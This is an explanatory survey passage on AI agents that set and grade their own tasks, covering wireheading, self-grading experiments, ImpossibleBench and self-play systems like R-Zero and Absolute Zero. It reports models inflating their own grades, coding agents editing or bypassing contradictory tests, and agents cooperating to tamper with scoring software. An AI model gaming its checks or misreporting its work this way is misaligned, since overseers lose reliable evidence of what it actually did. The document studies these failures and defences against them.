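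Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Most reward hacking exploits a measure that poorly captures the designer's aim, and a better measure can prevent it. Wireheading would defeat a better measure too, so the designer has to stop the agent from controlling the measurement. An agent that passes its own failed work is wireheading in this sense. Writing a loose criterion is closer to ordinary reward hacking, except that the agent created the bad measure itself. Picking an easy task is neither, because the agent did the task being measured.

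The mathematical model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can't fully see. At each step the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives an observation o. The designer's intended reward R*(s) depends on the true state, but the agent receives a reward R̃(o) that depends only on the observation.

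Ordinary task actions affect the observation only by changing the state. A wireheading action, a_w, affects the observation directly, much as a pupil might alter a mark in the teacher's book. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Africa and Ting assume that:

- a_w always earns an expected reward of 1;
- every task action earns an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1;
- a_w is available in every state.

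According to Lemma 1, a_w is then worth more than any task action in every state. An action's worth here includes future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

The proof compares the best each action can lead to. An agent that takes a_w at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no agent can collect more, because no reward exceeds 1. An agent that starts with a task action earns at most r_task in that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

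1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task,

which is greater than 0. For example, if γ is 0.9 and r_task is 0.8, an agent that always takes a_w collects 10, while one that starts with a task action collects at most 9.8.

In self-grading, the agent's action is a pair (y, g), where y is its answer and g is the grade it gives itself, and the reward is g. The agent can wirehead by setting g = 1 for any answer, even nonsense.

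Most of this result is assumed from the start. The assumption is that one action, a_w, always earns the highest possible reward and never becomes unavailable, while honest work always earns less. The only step left is to show that honest work now can't lead to more reward later, which is true because a_w already earns the maximum at every later step. The lemma describes only the best strategy for collecting reward, and it would take experiments to find out whether training would lead a real model to that strategy.

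Each part of the assumption can fail. If an auditor overturned some of the grades, a_w would earn less than 1. If a bad audit ended the agent's right to grade itself, a_w would become unavailable. If the agent could do some tasks perfectly, honest work on them would also earn 1.

An agent that chooses its own tasks can pick ones where honest grades are already high. For the agent with the assigned search function, honest grades average 0.3, so always awarding itself 1 gains 0.7 per attempt. If it corrects spelling mistakes instead, false grading gains only 0.05. Choosing the task therefore removes most of the incentive to grade falsely, but only because the agent can score well honestly on work of little value. Africa and Ting's agents could not choose their tasks, so neither the lemma nor the experiment covers this possibility.

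### Training two small models on their own grades

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Software scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training method made an answer more likely if its reward was above a running average and less likely if it was below. The researchers compared three conditions:

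- **Control:** the model answered, and the reward was the answer's true score.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model graded its answer, and the grade was the reward.

The models saw the same grading prompt in Honest and Selfgrade, so a difference between these conditions should come from what the grade does.

Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest. Llama's reward in Selfgrade quickly rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. On film reviews, inflation in Selfgrade was about 0.20. In Honest, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

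Most of the inflation on summarisation therefore appeared even when the grade did not affect the reward. Linking them added about 0.37. Some of this increase must come from worse summaries. If accuracy in Honest was close to Control's 0.20, the models' average grade for themselves rose by about 0.2 and their accuracy fell by about 0.15.

The 0.55 may overstate how overconfident the models were. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference, so a model that fairly rates such a summary at 0.7 would count as inflating its grade. This affects Honest and Selfgrade alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

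Africa and Ting suggest that grade inflation was worst on summarisation because the task is ambiguous, which makes the certain reward for a high grade more attractive. Their lemma is consistent with this explanation, because the gain from wireheading is at least 1 − r_task, which is largest where honest work scores lowest.

A model can wirehead and still do the task. In Selfgrade, Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, but Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Its reward didn't depend on correct sums, but an observer who checked only the answers might have concluded that self-grading was working reasonably well.

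The experiment is strong evidence that small models can learn to inflate grades when the grade is the reward, because the conditions differ in little else. It is weaker evidence about agents that set their own tasks, because the researchers set all three tasks, the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only way to cheat was to write a high number. Larger models may not inflate their grades, or may cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

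### Bias and incentive

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions separate two causes of lenient verdicts, bias and incentive. A bias is an error that a judge makes regardless of the verdict's consequences, like the lenient ratings that Khullar and colleagues found when a model's own patch appeared in its own turn. An incentive exists when a lenient verdict benefits the judge, so that training can teach it to be lenient. A new prompt or better evidence may reduce a bias, but an incentive remains until the verdict no longer affects the reward.

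Voyager's model is frozen, so when its critic passes a bad program, the error reflects a bias, not a reward for leniency. Such a system's prompts, the content it stores, or the training its model received before being frozen can still push it towards lenient verdicts.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, show how pressure can build up in a conversation without any change to the model's weights. They had one model play two roles, an author that edited college application essays and a judge that scored each version and suggested changes. The model started from 23 human-written essays and went through five rounds of editing. Human raters then scored every version using the same criteria as the judge.

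With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without the earlier conversation, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore rate the essays about as people did, but its ratings drifted when it saw the earlier edits.

The drift also depended on whether the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When they did, the gap between the judge and the human raters was clear, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. GPT-4 drifted less than GPT-3.5, though both models are now old. Pan and colleagues suspect that an author and a judge based on the same model make the same mistakes about what counts as good, so editing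 to raise the judge's score steers the essay towards those mistakes.

Neither role gained anything from a higher score, so there was no incentive in Africa and Ting's sense. But the loop had a similar effect, because each edit followed the judge's advice and moved the essay towards what the judge scored highly. As with self-attribution bias, a coding agent that regrades its own work in one long session is more prone to this drift than Voyager's critic, which starts from a new prompt each time.

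Storing programs can have a similar effect over many tasks. If Voyager's critic tends to pass a certain kind of careless program, the solver will see more stored examples of that kind and may write more of them, even though the model gains nothing from doing so.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a related problem in agents that keep a memory of past tasks and how well they went. The agents sometimes followed rules of thumb that had been associated with high scores, a behaviour the paper calls deployment-time reward hacking. For example, an agent whose records link refunds to satisfied customers might offer a refund to someone who only had a question. None of the models behaved unsafely in the same tests without a memory.

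*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated this kind of test with 11 leading models in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Unsafe behaviour became much more common once the agents could save their own successful attempts to memory. Another language model judged which responses were unsafe, so the exact rates depend on that judge. The users' questions came from outside the agents. An agent that sets its own tasks would also judge which attempts were successful and should enter its memory, so lenient judgements could affect its later behaviour.

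Earlier training is harder to examine. If it taught a model to overclaim, as the Tara Research team suspects, the frozen model's lenient verdicts would be a bias left by an incentive that no longer applies. Africa and Ting's Honest condition fits this idea, since the models overrated their summaries even when the grade brought no reward, though the harsh ROUGE scale may account for some of the overrating.

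Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades without any direct reward, because it understands that good grades influence whether people trust and deploy it. Even a frozen model could have this reason to be lenient. Their experiment could not detect such inflation. Researchers could test for it by giving a frozen model the same finished work several times and changing only the stated consequence of a pass, such as the end of the session or the release of the model. If the verdicts changed, the model would be responding to the consequences and not just misreading the work.

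### Gaming a check that someone else fixed

These incentives do not disappear when someone else sets the check. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents cheat on tests that other people wrote. They altered the tests for programming tasks from existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, and told the agents to follow the description and stop if the tests were wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions.

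Zhong and colleagues altered tasks based on SWE-bench. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which they had changed one expected result and 54% of those in which they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On shorter, self-contained programming problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may behave differently.

On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time with loosely worded instructions and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The weights were the same in both cases, which is clear evidence that a prompt alone can create or remove pressure to cheat. Letting models submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised their average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

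Cheating also depended on access to the tests. Someone else had written the tests, but by default the agents could read and edit them. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, although the agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left other ways to cheat.

External checks can fail on a much larger scale when agents work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 cooperated on ways to fool or tamper with the software that scored them.

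An external check doesn't remove an agent's incentive to score well without doing the work, but it makes that incentive harder to act on. The agent has to get around a check that someone else set, which usually breaks a rule and leaves evidence. An agent that sets its own task can score well by choosing to correct a spelling mistake instead of building a search function. This breaks no rule, so there is no violation to detect.

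Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, getting caught cheating earns −1, and cheating always passes the tests unless a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share q of cheating attempts, cheating earns (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average. An honest attempt at the search function earns 0.3 on average, so honest work earns more once the monitor catches more than 35% of cheating. Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors caught 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks and 86% to 89% on the shorter problems, which would be enough here. Monitoring doesn't change the average reward for choosing the spelling correction, which stays at 0.95.

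The same calculation shows an advantage of letting agents choose their tasks. Honest work on an impossible task gets no reward, so the monitor would have to catch at least half of the cheating to remove the incentive to cheat. An agent that sets its own tasks can drop an impossible one and try something else, as Voyager does after four failed rounds. Zhong and colleagues tested a limited version of this freedom by letting agents end a task and flag it for a person. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, though the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Evidently, agents cheat in some cases because they have no acceptable way to give up.

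Coding agents that write their own tests for a user's project fall between these cases. The user sets a standard, but the agent can pass by writing a weak test, and a monitor that checks for deleted or altered tests won't detect this.

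## Training a model on tasks it sets and grades itself

When Voyager's critic passes a bad program, the program goes into the skill library, but GPT-4's weights don't change. If the model is also trained on the verdicts, a wrong one changes the model that attempts the next task, and sometimes the model that chooses and judges it too. Deleting a bad program from a library is much easier than finding and removing the effect of one wrong verdict on a model's weights.

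Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Africa and Ting chose the tasks and trained models this way on the models' own grades. In the systems below, a model also proposes the tasks, so most of this evidence directly concerns self-set tasks.

### Counting a failure as a success at something else

An untrained agent fails at almost everything it tries, so it learns very little from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from its failures. Suppose a robot sets out for the door and ends up at the window. The training software keeps the attempt, changes its goal from "reach the door" (g) to "reach the window" (g′), and gives it a reward of 1 (R_g′ = 1). After many such attempts, the robot can reach many places, probably including the door.

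The relabelled success is real, since the robot did reach the window. But the software chooses the criterion after seeing the result, and an agent that logged its completed tasks this way would never record a failure. Relabelling is harmless in training because the model learns that these actions lead to the window, which is true whatever the original goal was. A success rate, however, has to be measured against the original goals.

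If goals are coordinates, software can relabel attempts without error. If they are phrases such as "tidy the kitchen", something has to describe what the agent achieved, and the description may be wrong. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, gave this job to a language model. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-based kitchen, where it can take 25 steps per attempt to pick up, cut and cook ingredients. ChatGPT does three jobs for it:

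- It invents goals, by combining two to four goals that the agent has already reached into a larger one.
- It relabels each attempt, by listing up to ten things the agent achieved and when.
- It scores each attempt, by reading the log and ruling on the original goal, its parts and the relabelled goals.

The scoring step therefore checks the relabelling, in case ChatGPT has described something that never happened. But ChatGPT does both jobs from the same log, so it may repeat the mistake.

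Colas and colleagues measured the scorer's accuracy, which Voyager's designers did not do for their critic. People labelled 100 attempts, 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The scorer wrongly rejected 9% of the successes and wrongly accepted 9% of the failures, so about 4 of the 55 attempts it accepted, or 7%, had actually failed. For goals that the agent reached in only 10% of its attempts, the same error rates would make about 47% of the passes false.

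In LMA3, Colas and colleagues saved money by using a simple learner instead of training a neural network on these scores. For each goal, the learner stores the shortest sequence of actions that has passed. This rule could make false passes worse, because if the scorer wrongly passes a sequence that stops halfway through a recipe, that sequence replaces a longer one that works.

LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 attempts. To check its skills, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals with programmed tests and searched the agent's stored sequences for ones that passed. They found working sequences for 98% of the goals, compared with 100% for an agent trained on those 69 goals. LMA3 learned useful skills, but this check didn't measure how many of its own 9,000 descriptions were accurate.

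### Rewarding a proposer for useful difficulty

A proposer rewarded when the solver succeeds will learn to set trivial tasks, and one rewarded when the solver fails will learn to set impossible ones, so designers reward tasks of intermediate difficulty.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have the solver attempt each proposed task several times. If r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

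r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver completes at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. With eight attempts, a task solved four times earns 0.5 and a task solved once earns 0.875. This pushes the proposer towards nearly impossible tasks, where a checker's errors matter most, because a single false acceptance would raise the reward for an impossible task from 0 to 0.875.

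The reward in Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, peaks in the middle instead. Their proposer, called the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common answer, the reward is

r_uncertainty = 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|.

A task earns a reward of 1 when five of the solver's ten answers match, and 0.2 when nine do. Huang and colleagues justify the peak at five with a lower bound on how much a solver can still learn from a task. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and is largest when p is one half. But the reward depends on how often the answers agree, and they can agree without being correct. A badly worded question that splits the answers evenly between two readings earns as much as a good hard one.

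Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by training the solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match. They also penalise questions that resemble others in the same batch. Without the penalty, the solver's average on maths benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* gives the proposer no reward. It prompts the proposer with earlier problems, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible by how often the solver passed them, and requests a new problem at a given level. This controlled difficulty only loosely, as the solver passed 55% of its attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

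Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to what a model can learn from a task. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, argues that uncertainty shows only how confused the solver is, not whether a problem would improve its use of tools. For example, a solver asked to predict a fair coin flip may split its answers evenly forever, so the proposer can keep earning the full reward.

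Rewarding learning progress, LP = SR(now) − SR(before), avoids this problem, because the coin question yields no reward once its success rate has settled at one half. The general framework in *Absolute Zero* rewards the proposer for the improvement the model should gain from training on a task, but in practice Zhao and colleagues estimate that improvement with the difficulty formula. Measuring improvement directly requires two success rates, which are comparable only if the checker was equally strict both times.

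### Progress that appears only in the verdicts

Suppose a solver truly succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and the checker wrongly rejects a share β of the successes and wrongly accepts a share α of the failures. The measured success rate is

m = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α.

In the following example, with invented rates, the solver doesn't improve at all, but the checker becomes more lenient.

| | Before | After |
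|---|---|---|
| True success rate (s) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False rejection (β) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| False acceptance (α) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Measured success rate (m) | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| False passes, share of all passes | 31% | 57% |

The measured gain on this task is 0.16. Under the learning-progress rule v = (1 − SR) × LP, from the survey of goal-setting agents described earlier, the task's value is 0.58 × 0.16, or about 0.093. Now suppose that on another task the true success rate rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while both of the checker's error rates stay at 0.10. The measured rate rises from 0.26 to 0.34, so the task's value is 0.66 × 0.08, or about 0.053. The agent would choose to practise the first task, even though it is learning nothing there and is improving on the second.

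A checker does much less harm when its error rates, α and β, stay constant than when they change. With constant rates, the measured gain is (1 − α − β) times the true gain, so progress looks smaller than it is but still shows up as progress if α and β add up to less than 1.

One cause of such a change is the grade inflation that Africa and Ting found when a model's own grades were its reward. But false acceptance can also rise when the checker is a separate, frozen model, because α depends on both the attempts and the checker. If the checker wrongly passes certain kinds of failed attempts, training teaches the solver to produce more of them, so the checker passes a larger share of the failures.

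Anyone who knew the error rates could calculate the true success rate as s = (m − α)/(1 − α − β), which gives 0.20 both before and after. But they would have to measure α again as the solver changed, using attempts whose real outcomes they knew.

### Grades from a program or a proof checker

In *Absolute Zero*, one model proposes and solves tasks, and its answers are graded by running Python code. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver gets two of these and has to work out the third. When the program is missing, the solver gets half of the example inputs and outputs, and its program must work on the other half, so it can't pass by memorising the examples.

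Python also checks each proposed task by running its program. It rejects programs that fail and runs the rest again to confirm that their output stays the same. Zhao and colleagues exclude programs that use certain risky packages. The proposer writes the program, but Python computes its output and checks the solver's answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way, without any tasks written by people. Its average score on coding and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in maths, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had trained only on code. Other people set these benchmarks, so the gain does not depend on the model's own grading.

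*Propose, Solve, Verify* uses a stricter checker called Verus, which checks mathematical proofs about programs written in Rust. A program that passes Verus meets its specification for every permitted input. Verus can still reject a correct program, for example because the solver's proof is not good enough. In terms of the example above, α is zero when measured against the specification, but β is not.

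Because some correct programs are rejected, the solver trains only on the programs that pass. A method that penalises failed attempts would sometimes push the solver away from a correct program, whereas here a false rejection only removes a good example from the training data.

An ablation shows how much this check matters. One group of models started from 274 existing problems and then took a version of HumanEval, a standard programming test, adapted for Verus.

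| Training | Correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Existing problems only, with verification | 11.0% |
| Existing and self-set problems, with verification | 16.2% |
| Existing and self-set problems, without verification | 7.8% |

Adding self-set problems helped when the solver trained only on verified programs. When it trained on all its programs, right or wrong, it did worse than a model trained without self-set problems.

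Running a program or checking a proof shows whether an answer is right, but not whether the task was worth setting. The system also uses Verus to screen the proposer's specifications, but only for validity. A valid specification might require a sorted list without requiring that it contain the original items, and a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The solver would pass every time, and the system would label the problem easy and keep it. The prompts ask for equal numbers of problems at each difficulty level, so the system is meant to include easy ones.

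Difficulty rewards do not solve this problem. A program that adds 17 to a number forty times has one correct output, but a small model may get it wrong in half of its attempts. The formula in *Absolute Zero* would give the proposer a reward of 0.5 for this tedious sum. The system also stores every valid task, even those that earned the proposer no reward, and later uses them as examples to prompt the proposer and to fill out the solver's training.

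Only an outside measure can show whether the tasks were worth setting, and the answer may differ between skills. Zhao and colleagues trained a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model that improved on every maths benchmark but fell from 73.2 to 71.3 on one coding benchmark. They also report that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning. Python's grading couldn't have discouraged this, since it covers only the final answer.

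### Grades from a vote

A maths question written in ordinary language doesn't come with a program that can be run to find the answer. R-Zero treats the most common of the solver's ten answers as the correct one. The solver then trains on the question and earns 1 for each answer that matches it and 0 for any other. If the most common answer is wrong, the training rewards the mistake and gives nothing for a correct answer.

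Huang and colleagues checked the votes against answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as always correct. They took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds of training. The votes were right on 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The grades became less reliable because the proposer was writing harder questions, as intended. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

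R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model and trains one to write questions and the other to answer them. Huang and colleagues also tried using a single model for both jobs, and compared the two setups in separate measurements on a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Round | Correct votes, two models | Maths score, two models | Correct votes, one model | Maths score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
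| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The model scored 42.6 before any training, so all these versions improved on it. But with two models, the gains after the first round were small, and by the fourth round the score had fallen below its first-round level. With one model, the score fell from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that writes its own questions is overconfident in answering them.

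The votes in this table are less accurate than in the check against GPT-4o. For the two-model system, Huang and colleagues used a larger sample here and took the correct answers from Google's Gemini. The measured accuracy therefore depends on which questions they sampled and which model provided the correct answers, but both sets of figures show the same decline.

Using one model for both jobs isn't always harmful. The model in *Absolute Zero* does both and improves. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model on planning and optimisation problems, presents shared weights as an advantage because what the model learns from each job helps with the other. In both systems, running code helps determine the correct answer. Sharing weights may be most harmful when the official answer also comes from the model, although no experiment here isolates this effect.

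Wrong votes only partly explain why R-Zero's scores eventually fell. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its votes were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes a model's output less varied and amplifies its biases.

### Grades from a separate model

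*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. To train it further, one Gemini model suggests tasks that the agent could probably achieve from its current position. Neither a program nor a vote can easily check whether the agent has done something like put out a campfire, so another Gemini model watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.

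The scoring model follows a rubric that rewards completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of video pairs. The team doesn't report how often the scoring model passed a failed attempt.

The team tested the training in ASKA, a game that SIMA 2 had not trained on before. It used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and opening a workshop's menu, to compare scores over time. At first, the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and on average it scored higher than people with hours of experience in the game.

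The same Gemini model supplied both the training scores and these results, so the graph would look the same if the agent had learned to produce videos that the model scored too highly. The agent may have beaten experienced players because it was more skilled, or because the rubric favours its style of play. The team could have checked this with programs that read the text on the screen, which it uses elsewhere in the paper to test agents in ASKA.

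Better evidence comes from another experiment, in which the Gemini task setter chose the training tasks. The team then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions to see how far it could get through the game's technology tree. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. People gave the instructions and the game determined what the agent could build, so the result doesn't depend on Gemini's scores. It shows that the training worked in one game, but not how many of Gemini's scores during training were right.

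The table compares the four systems.

| System | What issues the grade | Errors in the grade | Outside evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Not measured | Benchmark average rose from 40.2 to 50.4 |
| R-Zero | Most common of ten answers | 21% wrong in round 1, 37% in round 3 | Maths average rose from 42.6 to about 49, then fell |
| SIMA 2 | A separate Gemini model | Not reported | Got further in ASKA under human instruction |
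| *Propose, Solve, Verify* | Verus | No false passes against the specification, some false rejections | 16.2% on HumanEval, against 11.0% without self-set problems |

### When proposer and solver both win and nothing is learned

Several 2026 papers report that this kind of training often stalls or collapses. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) investigates why by changing one part of the training loop at a time. The proposer writes short Python programs, and the solver predicts what each will print. In some runs, the solver is rewarded for matching the real output. In others, it gives 16 answers and is rewarded for each according to how many of the 16 agree with it, regardless of the real output.

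Another experiment compared training with and without a check that admits a program to the training data only if it runs and prints the same output on two runs. Before training, the solver was right about 14% of the time.

| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the real output | 71% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Agreeing with its own answers | 67% | 0.2% to 0.7% |

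With the gate, even the solver that never learned the right answers performed almost as well as the one that had, but both became useless without it. Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training tasks matters more than how the system grades them.

The two solvers failed for different reasons. The one rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps, it was earning nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. The other was rewarded for matching the real output, but the proposer filled its training data with programs whose output changes from run to run, such as those that depend on random ordering. The grades accurately recorded what Python had printed, but the solver could learn nothing from them.

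Neither role has to cooperate with the other for this to happen, though it can look like collusion. In these experiments, the proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy. If the solver always gives the same wrong answer to a task, it earns 1 for agreement, and a proposer graded against the real output also earns 1 because the solver's accuracy is 0. One model played both roles, so both rewards pushed the same weights towards this useless state.

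Grading the proposer against the real output made this collapse faster. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer writes clear programs, and the solver settles on one answer more easily when the question is clear. Grading the proposer against the real output therefore did not make up for a solver that was free to ignore that output.

Small leaks in the gate were hard to notice from test scores alone. When the gate let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. But the solver's accuracy on held-out tests of the same task didn't clearly fall until the gate let through 40%. In the false-progress example, too, the reward rises without any gain in skill.

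These results come from one kind of task and a simplified copy of it. They are consistent with what happened to R-Zero, whose questions are in ordinary language and are checked only by a filter based on agreement, not by such a gate. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the proposer in such a system soon stops producing new kinds of question, and that standard measures of variety did not detect this.

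Models don't always collapse within a few rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 56.6%. Five rounds is a short test, though, and R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model showed no sign of collapse until its fourth round.

Some designers have responded by bringing back human input. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and self-set problems. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses no human input and adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. Disagreement can reveal that a question is hard or ambiguous, but if all the versions make the same mistake, their agreement makes the wrong answer look certain.

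## What false completions do to a skill library

When an agent like Voyager wrongly judges a task complete, it saves a faulty program to its skill library. Until someone deletes the program, the agent treats it as a working skill.

### After the wrong verdict

If the agent still carries rotten flesh from an earlier fight, Voyager's critic could pass a program that never hits a zombie. Voyager would then save the program under a name such as killOneZombie and add the task to its completed list.

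Later the agent sets itself the task of killing three zombies. Voyager searches for stored programs that suit the task, and the faulty one is a close match because its name describes what it was meant to do. Wang and colleagues tested this search only for relevance, and a good search finds a faulty skill as reliably as a sound one. The solver may then copy the program's approach or write a new program that calls it three times.

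False entries in the completed list also mislead the proposer, since a record of killing zombies makes a night expedition look reasonable. The proposer sees the inventory too, so it has some chance of noticing a false completion when the skill should have produced an item, such as an iron pickaxe. Fighting leaves much less evidence, and a coding agent's claim that a login page works is similarly hard to check unless something opens the page.

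A false rejection does less harm than a false completion. The agent loses a working program and may have to write it again, but it builds nothing on the mistake.

### How many faulty skills get in

Suppose an agent proposes 100 tasks. Fifty are impossible for it, and it succeeds in half of its attempts at the other 50. The checker wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones. These error rates are invented, but they are close to the 9% that Colas and colleagues measured for both errors in their language-model scorer.

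With one attempt per task, the agent succeeds at 25 of the feasible tasks and fails at the other 25. The checker passes 22.5 of the successes, 2.5 of the failures, and 5 of the impossible tasks. The library gains 30 skills, of which 7.5, or 25%, are faulty.

Voyager allows four attempts per task. On each attempt, a feasible task has a 45% chance of a correct pass and a 5% chance of a false one, so it has a 50% chance of passing. Over four attempts, 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%, of the feasible tasks pass, which gives about 42 working skills and 5 faulty ones. An impossible task passes within four attempts about 34% of the time, as in the earlier example of retries, which adds another 17 faulty skills. The library then has about 64 skills, 34% of them faulty.

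Retries nearly double the number of working skills and make the failed list more accurate, but they make the completed list less accurate. With one attempt, the agent can do 25 of the 70 tasks on its failed list (36%). With four attempts, it can do only 3 of 36 (9%), but the share of wrong entries on the completed list rises from 25% to 34%. After retries, the failed list is therefore fairly reliable, and more so than the completed list.

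Some improvements to this four-attempt example matter much more than others.

| Change | Faulty share of the library |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The checker never rejects a success | 33% |
| 90 of the 100 tasks are feasible | 14% |
| The checker passes only 2% of failures | 10% |

A proposer that avoids impossible tasks helps almost as much as a much stricter checker. This supports Voyager's instruction to the proposer not to choose tasks that are too hard, as long as the proposer's record of the agent's abilities is accurate.

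The calculation assumes that the checker's errors are independent across attempts, but real errors tend to repeat, as Voyager's probably would. At the other extreme, suppose the checker's errors are fixed for each task. It passes every failed attempt on one task in ten and rejects every success on one in ten, chosen independently. Four attempts then admit about 48 skills, of which 16% are faulty. That share is smaller than with a single attempt because retries give the solver more chances to succeed while the checker's errors stay the same.

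Errors that repeat are harder to remove, however, because the same checker will make the same mistake on a second look. The solver can also learn within the loop. A critic's advice helps an honest attempt, but it could also steer a failing program towards whatever evidence the critic accepts. If the chance of a false pass rose from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40% over the four rounds, about 35 of the 50 impossible tasks would enter the library.

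### Skills that call other skills

A program that calls three stored skills works only if all three do. If 34% of the library is faulty, the chance that all three work is 0.66^3, or about 0.29. With the repeating errors described above, it is about 0.59. Faults may also cluster, since a checker that misses failures in fighting will admit several bad fighting skills. If the three skills always worked or failed together, the chance would be 0.66, but the agent would be almost unable to do one kind of task.

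Faulty skills in the library lead to more faulty skills in the next batch. Suppose the agent sets itself 100 new tasks that each need three stored skills, and that with a sound library it could do all of them, again succeeding in half of its attempts. In about 71 of the tasks, at least one of the three skills is faulty, so every attempt fails. If the agent gets four attempts at each task, the checker still passes about a third of those 71. The library gains about 51 new skills, 53% of them faulty. With a sound library, the same solver and checker would have added about 94 skills, 10% of them faulty.

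False passes make up a larger share of what the checker lets through in the second batch than in the first because the agent fails more often, not because the checker is worse.

This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the solver must use stored skills unchanged. Voyager's solver is given the code of the programs it retrieves and any errors from the game, so it can repair a broken program or start again. An agent that calls skills without reading them lacks this protection.

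### Skills written before any attempt

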